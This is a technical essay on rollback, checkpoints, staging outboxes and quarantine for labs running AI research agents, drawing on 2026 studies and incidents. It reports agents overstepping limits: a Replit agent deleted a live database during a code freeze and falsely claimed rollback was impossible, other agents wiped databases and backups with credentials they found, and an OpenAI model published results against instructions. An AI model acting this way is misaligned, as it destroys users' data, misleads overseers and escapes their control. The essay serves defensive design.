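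The server that runs the language model often keeps a cache of text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation at every step. This cache is easy to overlook because it sits on another machine. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a cache left over from a discarded attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 test cases, even though the restored conversation no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The problem affects servers that keep one cache for a whole session, but not those that reuse a cache only where the text matches exactly. If a laboratory rents a model and cannot see the cache, Shah and Kathrotia recommend resending the restored conversation without relying on anything the server has kept.

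A laboratory should also record which version of the model the agent used, because an agent restored with the same context may make different decisions if the provider has since replaced the model.

### Which tools save which parts

No widely used tool covers the whole list. The table draws partly on a comparison in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that saves an agent's working environment between its actions.

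| Tool | Files | Running processes | Agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Those it tracks | No | No |
| File checkpointing in Anthropic's agent toolkit | Those changed with its editing tools | No | No |
| LangChain | No | No | Yes |
| CRIU | No | Yes | No |
| Podman, E2B | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgentRewind | Those in the workspace | No | Yes |
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | Adds a description of the restored state |

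Some checkpointing tools restore only part of an agent's state and environment. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* warns that the feature does not capture changes an agent makes through the command line, where research agents do much of their work. The feature also doesn't undo the creation or deletion of directories, and it leaves the conversation as it was, so the agent's context still describes edits that are gone. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that LangChain, a common framework for building agents, saves the agent's logical state, but that restoring this state cannot undo what the agent's commands did to the machine.

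Combining several tools covers more, but the copies have to come from the same moment. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up a database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores the report and leaves the database alone, the two disagree. Copies taken a few minutes apart can likewise add up to a situation that never occurred. Planarian avoids this by saving only between actions, when the agent is not halfway through a change. (It also tries to reverse what agents did to outside services, which calls for different methods.)

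Shah and Kathrotia suggest a simple safeguard for systems made of several tools. At each rollback, the software writes one record listing which copy of the files, conversation, memory and server cache it restored, and an automatic check confirms that the copies belong together. In their test program, writing each record typically took about 15 microseconds and 479 bytes.

Full snapshots are also becoming quick to take. Planarian copies only the files and the parts of memory that have changed since the last save. On system-administration tasks, it took snapshots ten times faster than a version that copied everything, and across administration and database tasks it added between 1% and 3% to the total time. The earlier calculation assumed frequent checkpoints with little overhead. These results make that assumption reasonable for agents and their files, but it may not hold for training runs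 with large models.

### Restoring the files and the conversation together

An experiment in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters to restore both an agent's context and its files. The system saves a copy of the context and of the workspace files each time the agent's model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can ask to go back. It then sees a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, picks one, and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores both copies and adds the note to the restored context. It does not repeat the earlier actions, so a message the agent sent before the checkpoint does not go out again.

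The researchers built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent has to meet in the same workspace. A checking program tests each submission and describes the first unmet requirement. The agent can then try again, but the run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 51 of the tasks (62.2%) when it could only continue from its current state, and 72 (87.8%) with AgentRewind. Success rates also rose in two other agent programs, from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%.

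One task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then catalogue a collection of images without altering six deliberately broken test files. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. Starting over each time with notes from earlier attempts restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and completed the task.

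The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Restores both but keeps no notes | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than no rollback. The agent then remembers an earlier situation while working among files from a later one, with no record of how they got there. A framework that saves only the conversation leaves the agent in roughly this position. Restoring only the files, as Anthropic's file checkpointing does, was at best slightly better than no rollback. The difference of three tasks could easily be chance, because in the study's main comparison about a quarter of the combinations of task, model and method did not end the same way in all three runs.

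The benchmark suits rollback well because its tasks involve many steps that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as deleting a database column. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

For a laboratory that wants to review less often, a more important limitation is that the study measured whether agents finished their tasks. The checking program reported failures to the agent immediately and, for the listed requirements, reliably. A silent error in a research programme produces no such signal, so ninety experiments may build on a bad result before anyone thinks of going back. The benchmark contains nothing comparable. Easy retries also carry the same risk as Bowman's loop, of selecting for work that merely passes the check.

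Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version in which a second AI model reviewed each action and blocked those it judged unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this version completed markedly fewer tasks than an agent without any safeguard. This result, too, is limited evidence for favouring rollback over approval in advance, because the benchmark gave no credit for preventing harm, which is the reviewer's purpose.

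### Notes that survive a rollback

Without notes from the abandoned attempt, AgentRewind did worse than an agent that never rolled back, probably because it repeated its mistakes and had only five tries at each requirement. A rollback therefore has to preserve some information from the discarded work, and someone has to decide what to preserve.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, treat this as a problem in its own right. Suppose an agent at step t goes back to an earlier step r. Let s be the state of its environment, h its context and M its stored notes. Their rollback is

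(s_t, h_t, M) → (s_r, h_r, M⁺),

where M⁺ is the old notes plus whatever the agent learned on the abandoned path. The environment and the context go back in time, and the notes move forward.

A separate AI reviewer decides when to do this. It looks at the work whenever the agent asks to go back, and also after a set number of steps. If it lets the agent continue, it gives the situation an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review follows after

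L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. A worrying run thus gets another look after L_min steps, and a promising one may continue for up to L_max. If the reviewer decides to go back, another step of the method chooses the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure was not yet present, which preserves as much sound work as possible.

The notes have four sections: the goal of the task, facts about how the environment behaves, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. They leave out the agent's current situation, which the agent has to learn from the restored copy, because a note such as "the file is ready" may be false after the rollback. Observations that depended on actions the rollback undid count as history, and the agent has to check them again before relying on them.

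On three sets of long tasks, the method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over existing methods. Yu and colleagues also prove that its best possible success rate is at least as high as that of any more restricted method. This is true because a system that may keep notes can also choose to keep none, but it doesn't guarantee that an actual agent will do as well, since the agent may choose badly.

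Yu and colleagues recognise that an agent can repeat a failure if it keeps too little information about it, and can rule out options that would have worked if it draws too broad a lesson from that one failure.

The leaked test answers show how the second problem could undermine a rollback in research. Suppose the researcher restores Monday's copy but keeps the agents' notes from the week. In one note, an agent recommends the new data-loading script because it raised the scores. In another, an agent reports that a competing method scored too low to be worth pursuing. Although the restored files would be clean, agents relying on the first note would bring the leak back, and agents relying on the second would keep ignoring a sound method.

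Autoresearch also keeps notes, in its results table. In the run with the linter, the table lists every idea that the agent tried at the wrong learning rate and discarded. Later agents that read the table may avoid those ideas, some of which might have worked at the learning rate the agent had chosen. After a reset, no branch leads to the discarded commit, and Git normally deletes such commits after some weeks. A reviewer who wants to repeat a wrongly rejected experiment therefore needs a separate copy of the commit.

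Notes also tend to lose their caveats when a model condenses them. Shah and Kathrotia cite one study in which methods for shortening an agent's context kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. In another, merging stored memories preserved claims but dropped the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. A note such as "failed once, at this learning rate" could easily become "does not work".

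Discarding all the notes is safe but wasteful, as AgentRewind's 51.2% suggests. When a person orders a rollback because of a known error, a sensible compromise is to keep the notes outside the restored copy and review them first. The reviewer can delete notes that rely on the faulty result, mark uncertain ones for another test, and add a note describing the error. This is practical only if each note records which results it came from. None of these studies tested this approach, because their agents or AI reviewers chose what to remember within a single task.

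### Copies the agent cannot delete

A checkpoint is also unreliable if an agent can erase it. Autoresearch gives its agent control over the repository that holds its checkpoints, and an agent that can reset a file can usually rewrite the repository's history too. This hardly matters for a small experiment on one machine, but three accidents in commercial software show what can happen when more is at stake.

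In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

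The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent's false statement that the data could not be restored is just as relevant for research, because Lemkin would have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it. A reviewer should therefore test a saved copy rather than ask the agent whether it works, even if the agent has no reason to mislead anyone.

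Lemkin's backup survived, but in February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online platform for data courses, lost his along with the database. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how he let Claude Code manage his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what exists. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and copied the old state file over from his previous computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on the list.

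In effect, the accident began with a partial restore. The agent restored an old file of saved state but left the rest of the system as it was, so a command that would have been harmless with the new file became destructive.

The command also deleted the automatic snapshots, because they belonged to the database. Amazon, the hosting provider, had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that the copy works.

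In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the hosting provider Railway's version of events, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the deletion took effect immediately. PocketOS's founder complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that it had restored the data by 27 April. Abdelwahab mentions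 that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but doesn't make clear whether one of them was used to restore PocketOS's data.

None of these agents was running a research programme, and nothing suggests that any of them meant to destroy backups. Grigorev's and PocketOS's agents erased backups, or made them inaccessible, as a side effect of deleting something else. Protecting against such accidents is fairly simple. A separate system, with credentials that no agent can read, should collect the copies, and agents should be able to add new copies but not change or delete existing ones. For code, that means a second repository that accepts new commits and rejects changes to existing history.

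A rollback must also leave the logs of what the agents did intact, because reviewers need them to find the cause of a problem. Shah and Kathrotia add that approvals must stay outside the restored state, because otherwise an agent with a person's permission to do something once could do it, return to the moment before, and do it again.

Railway now waits 48 hours before any deletion becomes final, and users can cancel it until then. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, which noticed the deletion at once. But if people review a programme only on Mondays, a deletion on Tuesday would become final on Thursday, before the next review. The waiting period has to be at least as long as the copies need to last, which was about 24 days in one of the earlier examples.

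A research laboratory can also adapt Grigorev's nightly test. Every so often, an automatic job outside the agents' control could restore an old checkpoint on a spare machine, repeat a short experiment and compare the score with the recorded one. If the difference were larger than the usual variation between runs, the checkpoint would be missing something that affects the results. For example, this test could have exposed the changed learning rate if the spare machine had no linter.

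## Holding back outside actions and publication

Even a checkpoint that passes such a test can restore only the laboratory's own machines. If an agent emailed a dataset's owner on Tuesday, restoring Monday's checkpoint removes the agent's record of the email but leaves the email in the owner's inbox.

### The output commit problem

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computer systems have long known this difficulty as the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes systems of many processes (running programs) that exchange messages and save checkpoints in case one of them crashes. If a process returns to a point before it sent a message, the process that received the message has to go back too, because otherwise its state would include a message that no process had sent. This is always possible inside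 the system, though it can waste a lot of computation. But rollback cannot erase a printed character or recover money that a cash machine has paid out. So before the system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state behind that output, whatever fails later.

The wait depends on how the system saves its state. If all the processes save their checkpoints together, an output has to wait until they have all finished. If they instead log each unpredictable event, such as an arriving message, a crashed process can replay the log to reach the same point, so an output has to wait only until the log is saved.

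The survey covers crashes, where the saved state is correct and the danger is losing it, but in research the saved state may be wrong. A laboratory could have perfect copies of everything behind a paper whose results depend on leaked test answers. The laboratory therefore has to hold the paper until somebody has examined the work, which can take days.

If reviews are S days apart and an agent finishes an output at a random moment, the output waits S/2 days on average for the next review. With the 4.2-day interval from the earlier table, that is 2.1 days. A conversation takes much longer if the agent needs a reply to each message before it can write the next. If it has to send five messages, the first waits 2.1 days on average. If the replies come quickly, each of the other four is ready soon after a review and waits almost the full 4.2 days for the next one, so the last message goes out after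 about 19 days.

Incoming messages also need care, because their senders may not send them again after a rollback. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to save each message before the program uses it. For example, a data owner might write on Wednesday to withdraw permission to use a dataset. Agents restored from Monday's checkpoint would have no record of the message and would keep using the data. A laboratory should store such messages outside the checkpoint and give them to the agents again after a rollback.

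### Keeping agents in a sandbox

The simplest response is to give agents no connection to the outside. This does not delay work that can stay in the sandbox, but anything that needs the outside world has to wait for a person or go undone.

A laboratory can reduce this problem by copying software libraries, papers and datasets into the sandbox in advance. The copies go out of date, and agents still cannot ask anyone a question. A less strict sandbox lets agents reach a short list of approved services through a proxy, a program that passes on their requests and records them.

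Some results have to leave the sandbox eventually, or there would be little reason to run the programme, but the sandbox itself provides no way to decide which ones should leave.

### Holding actions until someone has checked them

Staging means holding an action or output in a buffer until a person or program has checked it, so that it can still be cancelled. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's whole task. When the agent changes a file, the system makes the change in a shadow copy of the workspace, so the agent can build on it while the real file stays as it was. When the agent sends a message or a request to an outside service, Cordon puts it in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Before anything takes effect, it checks the files, the outbox and these records together. It then applies the changes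 and sends the messages, discards them, or asks a person to approve a particular action.

Checking the task as a whole matters because each step may look harmless on its own. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues that could leak the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and hold it, even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form.

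Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that led an agent to break a rule, for example by leaking a secret or deleting too many files. An unprotected agent broke the rule in all 45, and Cordon prevented every violation. The researchers also tried versions of nine existing kinds of protection, each on five of the tasks. These prevented 14 violations and detected another five only afterwards. The researchers built the tasks around five dangers that Cordon has rules for, so Cordon's perfect score is weak evidence about dangers nobody has thought of.

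None of the rules concerns whether a scientific result is true. A paper based on leaked test answers contains no secret and deletes nothing, so Cordon would probably let it through if the agent had permission to submit papers. Staging can keep the paper inside the laboratory until the next review, but the reviewer still has to find the leak.

#### What staging costs

Because the real files never changed, Cordon can undo a task by throwing away the shadow copy. In 15 trials, this took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no stray changes, and the task could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mostly in untracked files. Also deleting the untracked files solved the problem in 12 of the 15 trials. In the other three, the files still had the wrong permissions.

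The 4 milliseconds cover only local files, because Cordon has nothing left to undo by the time it has sent a message. They also exclude most of Cordon's work, which it does before anything goes wrong. The whole sequence of a failed step, a rollback and a check that the task could resume took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 with Git's restore. Both times are probably negligible for a laboratory that reviews its programme every few days.

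The running overhead is larger. On the 45 tasks, the average time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds (22.7%) when every request for approval succeeded. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks finished about a quarter faster than without Cordon, because the agent called its language model less often. There was one approval per task on average, so each must have taken about 12 seconds. With weekly review, the wait for approval would far exceed any delay from the software.

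Research may also involve much bigger workspaces than these tasks did. Cordon's prototype copies most of the working files before it runs a command, so it takes longer as those files grow. A laboratory with large datasets would do better with snapshots from a file system such as ZFS.

### Making up for an action afterwards

A compensating action is a new action meant to offset one that nobody can erase, such as a refund or a retraction. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed the idea for database jobs that take hours or days and would otherwise keep other users waiting. They split such a job, which they call a saga, into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, C₁ for T₁ and so on. The system guarantees that either the whole job runs,

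T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or it stops after some step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensation reverses the effect of one step without restoring the whole system to its earlier state. If a step reserves a seat on a flight, the compensating step subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Writing back the old number would erase any bookings or cancellations that other customers had made in the meantime. Similarly, loading an old checkpoint into a system that a laboratory shares with other people would erase their work since that checkpoint.

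Compensation is attractive for a programme with infrequent reviews because actions don't have to wait. But other people can see and use the result of each step before anyone takes it back, and with long review intervals they may have days to do so. Some actions also have no good compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and that a bank can stop a cheque, but they concede that firing a missile may be impossible to undo.

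The compensating step may fail as well. If its code has a bug, running it again will probably hit the same bug, and the system can then neither finish the job nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose keeping a second version of the code that works differently, or calling a programmer to fix the bug. They admit that calling a programmer is inelegant, but it is practical as long as one is available.

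A laboratory can limit these problems by ordering the steps carefully. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, recommends identifying the pivot, the step after which the job can only go forward. Every step before the pivot needs a compensating action, and every step after it should eventually succeed if the system keeps retrying. When agents prepare a paper, for example, they can upload a private draft and reserve a publication slot, both of which can be cancelled. The public release is the pivot and should come as late as possible.

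### When a rollback repeats an action

Rolling back can also cause new outside effects. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends someone $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends the money again.

Banks and other online services have a standard protection against repeated requests: each request carries a unique reference, and the service ignores a second request with the same one. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. But a restored agent writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. Setting the language model to always choose its most likely output does not reliably prevent this, because two runs can still differ slightly.

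Zheng and colleagues tested an agent with a simulated bank. It paid twice in all ten trials in which it was restored from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten without a restore. The experiment was small and used one model, but the difference is too large to be chance. They also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. The survey draws mainly on problems that users and developers reported, so it doesn't estimate how often actions are repeated.

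Research agents may rent computers, order data or write to people outside the laboratory. If the laboratory rolls back a week of work, the agents redo it and may repeat these actions. A data owner might then receive a second request that is worded differently and perhaps contradicts the first. A longer rollback leaves more actions to repeat.

A restored agent can also regain a single-use approval that it has already used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both of its trials. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. This supports Shah and Kathrotia's advice to keep approvals outside the restored state.

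As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request repeats an earlier action, the system would return the old answer to the agent and send nothing. If the request differs in substance, for example by paying someone else, the system would block it until explicitly instructed to treat it as part of a new line of work. They have not built this yet, and they acknowledge that the language model could misclassify requests.

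An outbox is a simpler, partial remedy if its record of sent messages survives the rollback. A reviewer who sees a new message next to a similar one sent the previous week can cancel the new one.

### Which actions can wait for a person

How much work this creates for reviewers depends on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough figure, based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a request) made by customers' agents. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

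The figure has several weaknesses as a guide to research. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data, although staff checked the method on internal data where they could. Some of the actions may have been simulated. The sample represents general customer traffic from late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of it software engineering. Claude also judged each call separately, so the figure leaves out harm that arises only from a combination of calls. The rate could be much lower for a research programme in a tight sandbox, and higher for one that buys services and writes to outsiders.

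At a rate of 0.8%, a million calls contain 8,000 irreversible actions. A person spending one minute on each would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. If Anthropic's own agents had the same rate, the billion decisions it analysed for August would include eight million irreversible ones, and reviewing them at the same pace would occupy about 800 people full time for a month. So a large laboratory cannot have a person examine every such action.

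The system could block every outside action it can't reverse, but that would give up a lot of useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that blocked actions it could not find a good way to reverse. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average success improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and business. It fell most for the capable agents, which are the ones a laboratory would want to use. For the two strongest, it fell in five of six combinations, and one of them went from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's requests. The score gives no credit for preventing harm, so some of the blocking may have been worthwhile.

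Kang and colleagues' classification of actions is more useful here than the blocking. They distinguish actions that have an exact inverse, those that are reversible only under certain conditions, those that can be compensated for at some cost, those that permanently use something up, and those that have effects outside the system. Under their classification, a series of actions is only as reversible as its least reversible step.

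Time can be one of those conditions. Railway, for example, lets users cancel a deletion only within 48 hours. A laboratory therefore has to sort its actions again whenever it lengthens the review interval.

An action can wait in a batch for the next review if the delay does little harm and the agent can continue without an answer. Batching similar actions also saves effort, because a reviewer can read 40 requests to data owners much faster than 40 unrelated messages. The following division is one suggestion.

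| Action | How to handle it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper, dataset or code | Hold it for the next full review | Up to one review interval |
| Writing to people outside the laboratory | Collect similar messages for a short daily check | Up to a day |
| Renting computers | Allow it automatically within a fixed budget | None within the budget |
| Downloading papers and software | Provide copies inside the sandbox | None for existing copies |
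| Reporting an urgent safety problem | Alert a person on call | Minutes or hours |
| Releasing model weights or dangerous information | Require separate approval each time | As long as the decision takes |

Without reviewing the research, someone can do the daily check by deciding whether each message is appropriate and whether the laboratory could accept having sent it if the work behind it turned out to be wrong. They can usually approve a request for data, but not an announcement of a breakthrough.

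Money spent on computers can't be recovered if the experiment was a mistake, but a budget limits how much the laboratory can lose between reviews. If it allows $5,000 a week, a week of bad decisions costs at most $5,000.

Potentially catastrophic actions should be kept out of batches, because a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless requests may approve the next one out of habit. Holding back the other actions reduces q, the rate of irreversible effects in the earlier formula, and so allows a somewhat longer review interval.

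### Publication

Publication is the main way a research programme affects the outside world. It is also one of the easier actions to hold back, because a paper needs no immediate reply and a delay of a few days does little harm to most papers.

Errors can surface soon after a large release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, describing progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others relied on a related construction, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI explained the flaw in each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and clarifying some assumptions.

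Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only the fatal errors found within a day. The quick withdrawal probably prevented most of the harm, since few people can have built on the results by then, and the two dependent manuscripts were OpenAI's own. If the sign error had been found a few months later, it might have affected work by people unknown to the company.

Holding the manuscripts until one person had read them all, at a rate of one a day, would have taken almost two years. Automatic checks are more practical where they exist. If a computer checks every step of a proof, for example, a sign error that invalidates the argument cannot get through, and the check takes almost none of a reviewer's time. Most experiments have no equivalent check, so their results depend more on human review.

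Releasing work before anyone has read it also leaves outsiders to check it. 金融界 reports that a group of mathematicians, whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work. The group described the release of more than 700 documents at once as a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. Correcting or withdrawing papers after release is normal scientific practice, but it works only if enough qualified people are willing to read them.

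#### Why withdrawal is a weak remedy

Withdrawing a paper is a compensating action, and it works less well the longer the paper has been public. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a paper from May 2025 that reported large benefits for students. Other authors had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it in 2026. Each of those authors would now have to learn of the retraction and decide whether their own conclusions still hold.

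Many readers never learn that a paper has been retracted. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4o, answered questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Newer models may do better, but the risk matters for automated research because agents read the literature too. A laboratory could retract a paper and roll back the work behind it, and its own agents could then find the paper online and use it again.

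Some problems with a paper take longer to surface than any laboratory could delay publishing it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend Reads* (2022) mentions a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. Holding papers back can therefore reduce the number of bad publications, but laboratories still need a way to correct those that get through.

A laboratory also needs to prevent agents from publishing on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model posted results publicly against its instructions. The company quickly closed the post, but other people still built on the results. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later restored it with more monitoring. As with backups, an instruction is not enough, so the laboratory should keep publishing credentials out of the agents' reach.

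#### What a delay costs

Holding a paper back also keeps it from the people most likely to find its mistakes. A laboratory's reviewers may share the agents' assumptions or have too much to read. An outside specialist who has worked on the same problem for years might quickly notice a flaw they missed. If the laboratory holds the paper back for another month, the programme may keep building on that flaw in the meantime.

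A simple calculation helps to decide when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a paper contains a serious error, d the chance that a review finds it, and H the cost of publishing it, measured in days of the programme's work. Reviewing the paper before release then saves pdH on average. If each day of delay costs c and the wait is t days, holding the paper is worthwhile when

pdH > ct.

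With invented values of p = 0.05, d = 0.5 and H = 100, the review saves 2.5 days' work on average. If the average wait is 2.1 days, holding the paper is worthwhile as long as each day of delay loses less than about 1.2 days' work. This is true of most papers, because the agents can keep working during the wait.

Waiting for a second review is harder to justify. If it has an independent 50% chance of catching what the first one missed, it saves only another 1.25 days' work and adds 4.2 days of delay. It is worthwhile only if a day's delay is less harmful than losing about 0.3 days' work. The benefit is probably smaller still, since reviewers who missed a flaw once are likely to miss it again. Sending the paper privately to two or three outside specialists would be a better use of the time, because they bring different knowledge and the laboratory can still cancel the release.

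Delaying publication can be the worse choice when the finding concerns safety. Suppose the programme discovers that a common way of monitoring AI agents misses a certain kind of sabotage. Other laboratories may be relying on that method now, and they remain exposed until they learn of the flaw. In the formula, c is then much larger and may outweigh the benefit of waiting. But a false alarm also does harm, because other laboratories might abandon a method that works.

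The laboratory can reduce the delay without skipping the check. A person on call could look at the finding the same day, have someone repeat the main experiment, and privately warn the laboratories that use the method. The warning can state how much the finding has been checked, and the full paper can wait for the normal review.

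## Quarantining trained models and generated data

Holding back papers and messages protects people outside the laboratory, but a faulty model can still do a lot of damage inside it. The model may run the agents that plan the next experiments, and its output may become training data for other models.

### Why nobody can cut an error out of a model

If an agent breaks a script, someone can reverse that one edit and keep the later ones. Model weights don't allow this. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them slightly at every step. In its simplest form, step t is

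wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, xₜ),

where wₜ stands for the weights, xₜ is a batch of training examples, g is the gradient (which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that batch) and η is the learning rate. Suppose batch 5 contains leaked test answers. Subtracting its update later does not remove its effect, because the training program computed the gradients for batches 6, 7 and all the rest at weights that batch 5 had already shifted.

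Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal what it learned from a particular example either, since they are billions of numbers with no separate place for each thing learned. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note that no efficient method measures what one example contributed to a finished model. A developer has to go back to weights saved before the model saw the example or train again from scratch. They count unlearning as successful only if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the example would have. They had privacy law in mind, and they note that repairing the damage from bad data requires less. A laboratory whose model trained on leaked test answers might be satisfied if its test scores became accurate again, but it would still need a way to show that they had.

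### Going back during training

Teams that train large models go back to earlier weights fairly often. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Google's researchers saw roughly 20 loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The same batches produced no spike when the researchers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping such batches only postponed the problem, which suggests that the cause lay in the weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that help set the size of each update).

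*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes the current routine for saving and restoring checkpoints. About every 250 steps, the training program saves the weights and the optimiser's state. A monitor checks the recent loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stays high for ten steps in a row and rises much higher at least once, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. A more sensitive test notifies the engineers without restarting the run. The team deletes most older checkpoints from the cluster but usually keeps one for every 5,000 steps.

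Returning to the latest checkpoint was usually enough, but in 40 cases the largest model's run had to go back further. In one of them, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the spike came back. Six of ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those failed within the next few steps. Training passed this point only after a return to step 196,000. Spikes then reappeared about a thousand steps later, and the run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint before going back slightly further worked. The newest checkpoint before a visible failure may therefore already contain the cause, even if the loss looked normal when it was saved.

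The monitor can only respond to problems that raise the loss. When the team trained a smaller model in the same family, its scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint with no matching spike in the loss. The scores had recovered by the next evaluation, so no rollback was necessary, but the monitor would also have missed a lasting fault of this kind. Leaked test answers would be even harder to notice because they tend to lower the loss.

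Restoring a checkpoint can also introduce a silent error. A training program loads the parts of its saved state separately, and *Plumbline* (2026) describes a run in which the optimiser for the model GLM-5.3-Flash did not recover its step count. The program continued training without reporting an error. Common optimisers use that count to scale their updates, so the resumed run can take steps of the wrong size. *Plumbline*'s checks compare each part of training with a trusted reference, and two kinds of check were the first to find 29 of 32 silent problems. A laboratory that relies on rollback should make this comparison after every restore.

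### What a late discovery costs

If a fault enters at step f, someone finds it at step g, and the clean checkpoints are k steps apart, the run loses on average

(g − f) + k/2

steps. More frequent checkpoints shrink only the second term, so the detection delay usually matters far more.

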